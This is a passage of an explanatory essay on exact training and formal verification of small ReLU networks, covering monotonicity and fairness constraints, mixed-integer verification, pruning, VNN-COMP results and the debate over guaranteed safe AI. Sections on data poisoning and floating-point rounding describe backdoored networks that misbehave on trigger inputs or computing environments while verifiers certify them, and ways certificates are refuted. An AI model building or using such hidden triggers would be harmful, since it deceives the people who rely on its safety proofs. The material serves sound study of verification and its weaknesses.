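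An exact solver can add the constraint f(0) ≤ f(1) ≤ f(2) to the training problem, but this doesn't rule out the network above, which satisfies it. The network also satisfies the stricter constraint that the slope be positive at 1 and 2. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem, because a dip can fit between any two of them, and three extra neurons are enough to create one.

A limit on the slope helps bound the output between examples. The slope of f is always between −5 and 5. For any function with this limit, the values at 1 and 2 guarantee that the output between them is at least −1. If the examples were 0.001 apart, the output could dip by at most 0.002. That spacing takes about 1,000 examples per unit of length with one input, but a grid this fine would need about 10³⁰ examples with ten inputs.

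Fairness constraints have the same weakness. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income x and records a group g, which is 0 or 1. If x + g − 1 replaces x in the last three neurons of f, those neurons stay off for everyone in group 0 with an income up to 2. Both groups then get the same scores at incomes of 0, 1 and 2, so the network satisfies a constraint requiring equal scores at the training examples. But at an income of 1.5, group 0 gets a score of 1.5 and group 1 gets 0.5.

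A penalty on the number of neurons would make the solver choose ReLU(x) over f, because ReLU(x) fits the three examples with a single neuron. ReLU(x) also never falls. On other data, the sparsest network can be the wrong one, as in the earlier example with a coincidental third input. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, the third input x₃ always equals −(x₁ + x₂) in the training data, and the prediction should never fall as any input rises. The sparsest network that fits is then ReLU(−x₃), whose prediction falls as x₃ rises. The network that adds x₁ and x₂ also fits, and its prediction never falls as any input rises.

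### Building the property in

Some properties hold for every input if the weights meet a simple condition. A ReLU neuron's output never falls as its sum rises, so if no weight in the network is negative, raising an input can never lower any sum, any activation or the final prediction. Adding the constraint w ≥ 0 for every weight to the training program is enough to ensure this, and the biases can have either sign. Setting all the weights on the group attribute g to zero guarantees that two applicants who differ only in g get the same score, although other inputs may still reveal the group.

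The condition also excludes many networks that have the property. ReLU bends upwards, and only a negative weight can bend the curve back down, so the slope of a network without negative weights never decreases. On the farm's four plots, the best network of this kind, whatever its size, is the single neuron from the branch-and-bound example, with an error of 0.0258. The network max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) also never falls, and it fits all four plots perfectly, but it needs a negative weight to level off. A certificate of optimality for the restricted class would not show this loss of accuracy.

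The alternative is to impose the property itself, but over an interval it amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of inputs, and a solver needs a finite list. A loop can build that list gradually:

1. Train the network with the property imposed on a few inputs.
2. Search the whole region for a counterexample with a verification program.
3. If the program finds one, add a constraint for it and train again. If the program proves that none exists, stop.

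For f, the search might return the inputs 1.25 and 1.5. The new constraint f(1.25) ≤ f(1.5) excludes f, but the next network could dip between 1.5 and 2 instead. With real-valued weights, the loop can run forever. If the class is finite, for example because the weights are whole numbers within fixed limits, the loop must end, since each round excludes at least one network.

The constraints on the list are only part of the full property, so a lower bound on the training objective under those constraints also holds for every network that has the property throughout the region. If the loop ends and the exact solver has closed the gap, the final network therefore has the best training objective of any network in its class with the property. A loop that trains with gradient descent can end with the same proof of the property, but it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by requiring it.

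Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification programs and mention Cersyve, a toolkit that uses verification to guide the training of safety certificates for control systems. Each certificate is a network that marks out a set of safe states the system should never leave once inside. The proof has to cover every state within fixed limits, which is practical because the nine control tasks have only two to six state variables each.

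### Verifying a trained network

Verification optimises over a trained network. Fang and Serra (2026) explain in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that this keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs, whereas training does the reverse. The ReLU inequalities stay the same, but every product of a weight and an activation is now a known number times an unknown, which is linear. This removes the difficulty that forced compromises in exact training, and the program needs at most one binary variable per neuron, however many training examples there were.

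If f never decreased, f(x) would be at least f(1) = 1 for every x between 1 and 2. To test this, a solver minimises f(x) over that interval. The sum inside the first neuron lies between 1 and 2, so the neuron is always on and needs no binary variable. The sums inside the other three range from −0.25 to 0.75, from −0.5 to 0.5, and from −0.75 to 0.25, so each of these neurons can be on or off and needs a binary variable.

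The solver first lets the three binaries take fractional values. This allows activations of up to 0.75(x − 1) in the second neuron and 0.25(x − 1) in the fourth. Both have an output weight of −4, so the worst case is that they are as high as possible. The third neuron has a weight of 8, and its activation is at least max(0, x − 1.5). Together these give

f(x) ≥ x − 3(x − 1) + 8 max(0, x − 1.5) − (x − 1) = 4 − 3x + 8 max(0, x − 1.5),

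which has its minimum, −0.5, at x = 1.5. Running the network at that input gives 0.5, which is below 1, so x = 1.5 is a counterexample and the question is settled.

The bound of −0.5 is too low to rule out an output below 0.4. To settle that question, the solver would branch on the third neuron, which splits the interval at 1.5, and recompute the limits on the other sums in each half.

| Inputs | Neurons that can be on or off | Lower bound on f |
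|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

This proves that f never falls below 0.5 between 1 and 2. A verification method is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves a property or finds a counterexample. The first bound alone is sound but incomplete. Branching makes the method complete, apart from rounding errors.

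Testing directly whether f ever falls requires two copies of the network with the same weights, one with input x and one with a larger input x′. The program then maximises f(x) − f(x′). The maximum here is 0.75, at x = 1.25 and x′ = 1.5. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old specification format could not express properties involving more than one copy of a network. A new version in 2026 can, and the competition added a set of monotonicity problems in that format.

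### Why sparse networks are faster to verify

The sparse alternative ReLU(x) is trivial to verify for inputs between 1 and 2, because its only neuron is always on there and the program has no binary variables. In larger networks, sparsity shortens the search for a proof, but a search is still needed.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture of 692 ReLU neurons, only one of which was trained with an L1 penalty. For each of 100 test images, they tried to prove that changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 could never make a randomly chosen wrong digit score higher than the correct one. They limited each run to 30 minutes.

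| Formulation | Average time without L1 | Average time with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with new inequalities | 174 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Big-M with the solver's standard settings | 1,233 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Formulation with extra continuous variables | 890 seconds | 1,120 seconds |

The new inequalities tighten the relaxation. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) for inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, its activation is 0, but the usual relaxation allows 0.25. Adding the inequality a ≤ 0.5x₂, which holds for every input in this range, excludes that value.

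Only 4% of the weights in the L1 network were exactly zero, compared with 0.3% in the other network, so missing connections cannot explain much of the difference. More likely, the penalty made many weights small, so the sums inside the neurons varied less within each region. On average, 73% of the neurons were always on or always off within a region, compared with 28% in the other network, which left about 190 binary variables instead of 500. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, though, because Anderson and colleagues also trained the L1 network for more passes through the data and at a lower learning rate. The L1 network was slightly more accurate on test images, at 98.0% against 97.2%.

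Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) later tested actual pruning on a larger scale in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained 1,040 networks to imitate either a hilly function of two inputs or a chemical process, then used a solver to optimise over each network. For the hilly function, this meant finding the input with the lowest output, which is the same calculation as proving that the output never falls below some value. Pruning made the solver between 10 and 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Many unpruned networks with 50,000 or more parameters reached the two-hour limit, but even networks that started with 200,000 became solvable after enough pruning.

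Part of the gain comes from having fewer binary variables. Removing a neuron removes its binary variable, and removing all of a neuron's incoming weights can do the same. In a network with 20 layers of 102 neurons, removing 95% of the weights eliminated 55% of the binary variables.

Pruning also tightens the big-M constants. The quickest way to find limits for a sum is to assume the worst case for each term separately. The width of the resulting range is then the sum, over all terms, of the absolute weight times the width of the activation's range. For the output of f between 1 and 2, this is

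1 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 9,

although the true output varies by only 1.5. Setting the weight of 8 to zero would cut the width to 5. ReLU cannot widen a range, so narrower limits in one layer also mean narrower or equal limits in every later layer. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that removing weights can never widen these ranges as long as the remaining weights stay the same. Retraining after pruning changes those weights and could undo the gain, but in their experiments the average width still fell steadily as sparsity rose.

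The speed came with a loss of accuracy that varied by network. The loss was largest in the smallest deep and narrow networks, where removing 99% of the weights raised the average percentage error by up to 70 percentage points. Mild pruning slightly improved some small networks. An L1 penalty had no general advantage in this study, since an L2 penalty gave equally good or better combinations of speed and accuracy.

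*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) adds training penalties for three things that slow the solver: wide limits on the neurons' sums, neurons that can be either on or off, and a loose relaxation. These penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive. A network therefore doesn't need many zero weights to be easy to verify, provided its neurons rarely switch between on and off within the region.

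None of these gains required globally optimal weights. Tsay used gradient-based training, and a verification program works with any fixed weights. Optimality does not make the proof easier either, since f and ReLU(x) are both optimal on the three examples but only one of them needs binary variables.

Pruning produces a different network, so a proof for the pruned network does not carry over to the original, though a counterexample sometimes does. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) search for counterexamples in a pruned copy and test each one on the original network. On problems with a five-minute limit, this often found a counterexample for the original sooner than searching the original directly. If the search finds nothing, the original may still have a counterexample. Anyone who wants a proof has to prune first, then verify and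 use the pruned network.

### What verifiers can now handle

The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets of problems, up from eight teams and 25 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem has a network, a specification and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

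The most successful programs now replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, instead of leaving the whole problem to a general mixed-integer solver. They propagate the resulting bounds through the network on a graphics processor and branch where the bounds are too loose. In the calculation for f, the line (3/8)(x − 1.5) can replace max(0, x − 1.5) from below. The lower bound on f is then 4 − 3x + 3(x − 1.5), which is −0.5 for every x, so the program gets the same bound as the solver without solving an optimisation problem.

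The smallest networks in the competition had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. The largest networks in Toro Icarte and colleagues' exact training runs had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. But a network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. The 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let just one pixel vary. Most of the image problems concern small changes to a single picture, so a proof for one picture doesn't guarantee anything about another.

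When a network has fewer inputs, a proof can cover far more of the inputs it will encounter. ACAS Xu is a group of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, individual proofs took seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each proof.

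Proofs about single images can still support a claim about new ones. The competition included image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify. One of them classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, the verifier proved that the classification would stay correct after any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The classifier was not trained on these photographs, so Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the verifier could prove the same for at least 64.8% of new photographs from the same source.

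Part of the shortfall may come from the verifier rather than the network. On this classifier, 6.6% of the runs reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. A wider version was proven safe on a smaller share of photographs, 60.3%, but 14.3% of its runs timed out. If every unsettled photograph were safe, the shares would be 72.6% for this classifier and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

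Verification programs also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect result in the main track, while two others gave 94 and 58. These counts include missing counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems and is not on the list of incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network, but a false proof is hard to notice if no other program finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a network rounds its numbers when it runs.

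### Altered training data

All these proofs take the trained network as given, but an attacker can change the network by tampering with its training data, which is known as data poisoning. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) cite attacks that severely damaged a model's predictions by altering less than 1% of its training examples. They seek to determine the most damage that any permitted alteration could do.

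Their program encodes the altered training data, every step of gradient descent, and the trained network's predictions on test examples. For each training example, a binary variable s records whether the attacker changes it, and the sum of these variables can be at most n. If a change can move an input x by at most ε, the altered input must lie between x − εs and x + εs, so it stays the same when s = 0. The attacker can also flip labels or, in another version, replace whole examples with any others within fixed limits.

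The solver then maximises the damage, such as the number of wrong test predictions. The global optimum is the worst attack possible within the limits, so its value is a guaranteed cap on the damage. If the solver stops early, its bound on the damage is still valid. Earlier methods, such as Abstract Gradient Training, also give valid bounds, but they overestimate how much the weights can change at each step, so the bounds can become too loose to be useful.

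The guarantee covers one training procedure with one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so a different random seed needs a new certificate. It assumes an attacker who may know everything about the training but can change only the data. The program is also very large, because the weights are unknown again and each neuron needs a separate binary variable for every example at every step. A network with 16 hidden neurons trained for ten passes over 100 examples needs 16,000 binary variables for its activations alone. Sosnin and colleagues achieved exact certification for small, linear models.

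These certificates require a globally optimal attack, but the network itself is trained by ordinary gradient descent. If the network is globally optimal and the objective is the number of misclassified training examples, a simpler certificate is possible. Suppose the best network makes 4 mistakes on 100 examples and classifies a new patient as ill. The solver runs again, this time requiring the network to classify this patient as healthy, and proves that every such network makes at least 11 mistakes.

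Altering one example changes any network's number of mistakes by at most one. After three alterations, the original network makes at most 7 mistakes, and every network that classifies the patient as healthy still makes at least 8. Exact training on the altered data would therefore still return a network that classifies the patient as ill, whichever three examples the attacker changed and however they changed them. In general, to rule out n alterations, the two numbers of mistakes must differ by more than 2n before any alterations.

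This certificate does not depend on a random seed, but it assumes that the solver also reaches the optimum on the altered data. If the solver may stop with up to g more mistakes than the optimum, the difference must exceed 2n + g. Gradient descent gives no value for g, so the argument does not work for it. The certificate covers only one patient, and each additional patient requires another solver run.

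## From a proved property to behaviour in use

A certificate of optimality and a proof about a region both apply to one fixed set of weights. Anyone who relies on the network also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, that the computer's arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof, that the rest of the system behaves as expected, and that the proved property is the one that matters. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the proof is correct.

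### When the data change

The bounds on error for new data require new cases to come from the same source as the training and test data. Call that source P and the source in use Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. One such event is that the network misclassifies the next case, so

error under Q ≤ error under P + total variation distance.

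If the error under P is 0.05 and the distance is 0.30, the error in use can be as high as 0.35. It reaches 0.35 if cases the network misclassifies replace correctly classified cases that made up 30% of the total.

A shift from P to Q can change the difference between two networks' errors by twice as much as it can change either error. Suppose a certificate and enough data show that the network's error under P is at most 0.06 above that of the best network in its class. Under Q, this network's error can rise by 0.30 while another's falls by 0.30, so the difference can grow to 0.66. In the earlier example, no network in the class could have a population error below 0.18. After a shift of 0.30, this limit no longer rules out zero error.

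The distance can also be large when nothing important has changed. Suppose the farm has always recorded fertiliser to the nearest tenth of a unit, and a new sensor adds 0.01 to every reading. The old sensor could not have produced any of the new readings, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. Yet the predictions of max(0, x − 1) change by at most 0.01, because its slope is never more than 1.

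That limit on the slope holds for every input, so changing the mix of inputs cannot invalidate it. But it applies only to the network's predictions. If the farm plants a variety that responds to the first unit of fertiliser, the predictions will be wrong even though the limit still holds.

### Equally good networks that differ in use

A shift in the data distribution can affect one network much more than another with the same test error. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources, and the procedure does not favour the one that behaves well there.

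Some failures occur because the wrong model scores best on the training data. This differs from underspecification, where a model without the fault would score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor for those images had to use it. In practice, the network would be part of the diagnosis, and doctors might not have marked the lesion yet.

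D'Amour and colleagues tested whether poor performance came from the data or from an underspecified training procedure. They trained the same model repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which compare subgroups, change the data in a known way, or alter single inputs to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. If every model gets worse by the same amount, the data are probably the cause, but if the results vary between models, the procedure is underspecified. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

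In a later example from Lan and colleagues (2024), a counting network fitted the training strings slightly better than the hand-built network but failed on longer strings.

An exact solver run twice on the same problem with the same settings will usually return the same network. The random-seed test would then show no spread, which would be misleading because the alternatives still exist. In the example with fertiliser and water, only a new sample could have shown that the solver had picked the wrong input.

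A solver allows a more direct test. It can constrain the training objective to stay within a chosen tolerance of the optimum and search for the network that makes the most errors on the stress test, then search again for the one that makes the fewest. If the two error counts are far apart, the training data do not determine how a near-optimal network behaves under that stress. For now, this is realistic only for linear models and very small networks.

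### Rounding in the finished network

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers usually run the network in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. For x between 0 and 4, ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the result is 0.

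Ordinary functions can lose a proved property in the same way. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but increasing that input by about 0.000003 lowers the output by about 0.00000006.

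Floating-point error can defeat verification programs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Jia and Rinard, reports false proofs from two of them. According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Zombori and colleagues later deliberately built networks that misbehave on certain trigger inputs even though a verifier certifies them as robust. Szász and colleagues used the computing environment as the trigger, for example the numerical precision or the order in which the machine adds numbers.

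The order of operations matters because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when calculated from left to right. If the machine adds the 1 to the first number before subtracting, it gives 0. This difference can act as a switch in a network, making it behave well on the developer's machine but badly on the customer's.

Murray's own experiments concern a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. It approves an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than this bound times the size of the permitted change to the image. The certifier uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

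For three ordinary image networks, Murray easily found false certificates, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the sizes people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no permitted change that flipped the answer for a certified test image. Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and 9,549 of 10,000 test images were still certified. For 24 of them, the search now found a permitted change that flipped the answer. After similar alterations to the other two networks, it refuted 204 certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for small photographs. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

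Rounding therefore seems to pose little danger to an honest developer with an ordinary 32-bit network. It poses more danger to someone who buys a network from a stranger, because a proof in exact arithmetic does not distinguish between the two kinds of network.

Rounding can also cause errors in the certifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network whose two scores are εx and −εx, where ε is a tiny number. An earlier certifier rounded its bound on the network's sensitivity down to zero, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the answer. It therefore certified every input as robust, even though the answer flips when x changes sign.

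Murray corrects the check by adding a proven limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. The table shows, for 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test images that a network classified correctly and the certifier approved. The last column uses a tighter limit, based on measurements from a more precise run of the network.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
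|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The new check approved none of the images whose certificates the search had refuted. In a separate test on physics data, the number of percentage points lost to the check rose from 0.4 to 5.9 as the hidden layers widened from 128 to 1,024 neurons, so a network with 16 neurons per layer should lose very little. But in 16-bit arithmetic the check approved nothing, and specialised chips often use 16 bits or fewer. Murray also points out that the machine-checked proof covers the method but not the program that ran the experiments, which is separate, unverified Python code.

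One could instead verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11%, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

Small exactly trained networks can avoid rounding error more easily, by using whole numbers. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks for integer-only processors, using a mixed-integer program that reproduces the processor's computation bit by bit. The ternary networks of Toro Icarte and colleagues are simpler still. Their first layer adds and subtracts up to 784 pixel values of at most 255, so no partial sum exceeds 199,920. The 32-bit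 floating-point format stores every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. These sums therefore involve no rounding, whatever order they are computed in, and a proof in exact arithmetic applies to the running network.

For other networks, the remedy is to prove the property with enough margin to absorb rounding error. If the correct class leads by 0.5 and rounding can move each score by at most 0.1, the lead stays at 0.3 or more. *TAO* (2025) sets limits on such errors for each operation, as part of a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network properly. The protocol accepts any result within these limits because different machines can give slightly different outputs. But some of the limits come from measured errors and may not hold for every input in the region, as a proof requires.

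### The system around the network

A network receives its inputs from other software and passes its outputs on. Suppose a verifier proves that a patient's risk score stays between 0.48 and 0.58 for all plausible measurement errors. If the clinic treats patients with scores above 0.5, the decision can change within the proven range. A clinic that later raised its threshold from 0.45 to 0.5 would introduce this problem without changing the network or the proof.

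The proof can include simple parts of a system, but people's reactions are much harder to include. Rescaling an input adds one linear layer, and a threshold adds one inequality. If a sensor can be off by 0.1, the verifier can widen the region by 0.1 on each side.

The farm example shows how using a network can change the data it is applied to. Suppose extra yield sells for 1 per unit, fertiliser costs 0.3 per unit, and the farm uses max(0, x − 1) to choose the most profitable amount of fertiliser, up to 4 units. Predicted profit rises with every unit beyond the first, so the farm applies 4 units to each plot, expecting an extra yield of 3 and a profit of 1.8. The real extra yield is 1, so the farm loses 0.2 per plot. With 2 units it would have earned 0.4.

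The squared error on every plot is now 4, compared with a population error of 2/3 when the amounts were spread evenly. The farm caused this shift itself by following the predictions, which led it to choose the amount where they were least accurate.

Retraining on the new harvests may not help, because they all have the same input, 4 units, and the same answer, 1. Any network that predicts 1 at 4 units fits them perfectly, including one that predicts 1 for a plot with no fertiliser, and a solver could correctly certify that network as optimal.

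Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning about self-driving cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (With 95% confidence, the limit is about three per million miles.) But the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them.

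### Who writes the specification?

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The network that lost the farm money meets the requirement that more fertiliser never lower the predicted yield, and fails only the requirement that predictions never exceed 1. Robustness proofs have the same limitation. A proof that small changes to a picture never alter its classification can hold for a picture that the network misclassifies, and it then guarantees the same wrong answer for every slightly changed version.

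Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs from networks to their effects on the world. Their "guaranteed safe" system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should include effects that might not happen rather than omit ones that might.

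Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing finds failures but cannot rule them out. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Testing also relies on conditions in use resembling the test conditions, but Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will change them.

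In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting conditions. Defenders of the approach cite the Mars lander Perseverance as a success, but Dickson notes that the proof there covered only the onboard software, not the landing or a short circuit in the computer.

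*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the equipment is safe up to 60, that bound is enough to prove safety without knowing the exact starting temperature. A monitor can compare the model with what happens and hand control to a simpler, more cautious system when the two differ. It is then enough to prove that, over the next few steps, the main system will stay in states from which the cautious one can recover.

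This works if the model is broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove something. If the equipment were safe only up to 40 degrees, the same true model would prove nothing and the system would have to stay off. For an assistant that gives advice to millions of people, a model that covered everything people might do with the advice would include harm after almost any answer, so the verifier would reject almost every answer. With a narrower model, the verifier could approve some answers, but only because the model left out things that can happen. The critics seem right about open-ended settings like this one, while the defenders have a good case for power grids, vehicles and other systems whose physics engineers already model.

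Two recent papers reach similar conclusions about a related kind of world model, one that an AI system learns in order to predict its surroundings. This is not quite the kind Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds current ones brittle under real, safety-critical conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues against guarantees that cover every goal a general agent might have, and certifies only some of the steps the agent's implied model predicts. In a test where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the important steps were those leading to the key and the door.

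Another reply to the critics, from a commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. This is most plausible for software, where people write the rules, and the British research agency ARIA has turned to software first. Its programme's original plan, from 2024, aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI systems write proofs, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them.

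Ammann agrees with the critics about where the difficulty lies, though for different reasons. She writes that as computers take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people have to check.

Exact training does not by itself supply a world model, a specification or a verifier. The training data list past cases and do not describe what happens after the network acts. The objective is an average, so a fatal mistake counts the same as a harmless one unless someone weights them differently. The solver used for training can also serve as a verifier, but the world model and specification must then come from somewhere else.

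The networks trained with solvers are also far smaller than many in use. The largest that Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their solvers had 12,960 weights. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 77,000 times as many. Training even one of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks on 100 examples would need 30,000 binary variables, more than nine times as many as Toro Icarte and colleagues' largest programs had for their hidden neurons. Checking a property is much easier to scale than training, and Murray notes that certifiers of the kind described above have reached billion-parameter models.

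### Using a small certified network

The owner of a small network can help keep it within the conditions of its proofs, most simply by refusing inputs outside the verified region. For max(0, x − 1), the requirement that predictions never exceed 1 holds for amounts up to 2 units. If the farm had used the network only in that range, it would have applied 2 units and earned the full 0.4 per plot. For larger amounts it would have needed another method, such as an agronomist's judgement.

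With images, the verified regions are so small that a new picture will almost never fall inside one. The system can instead run the check on each picture as it arrives. Murray's check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds, and any picture that fails can go to a person. A picture that passes may still be misclassified, since the check covers only robustness.

The owner should also watch for shift. Suppose 2% of past inputs fell outside the verified region, and then 12 of the next 200 do. If the source had not changed and the inputs were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be below 0.1%. This check needs no correct answers, but it misses changes in the relation between inputs and answers, such as those caused by a new crop variety. To detect those, the farm has to keep comparing measured harvests with the predictions. Either way, the farm learns of a shift only after it has begun. *In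 response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

Any change to the weights, their numerical format, the hardware, the preprocessing or the decision threshold can invalidate a proof, so the owner has to repeat it or show that the change doesn't matter. For a small network this may take seconds or minutes. New training data also invalidate the certificate of optimality, and renewing that can take hours, but the farm could use a retrained network as soon as it passes the region proof and a fresh test. Ammann adds that people who did not produce a proof need a reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. For a small network, the owner can easily provide part of that reason by publishing a checksum of the weight file with the proof, so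 that anyone can confirm that the weights are the same.
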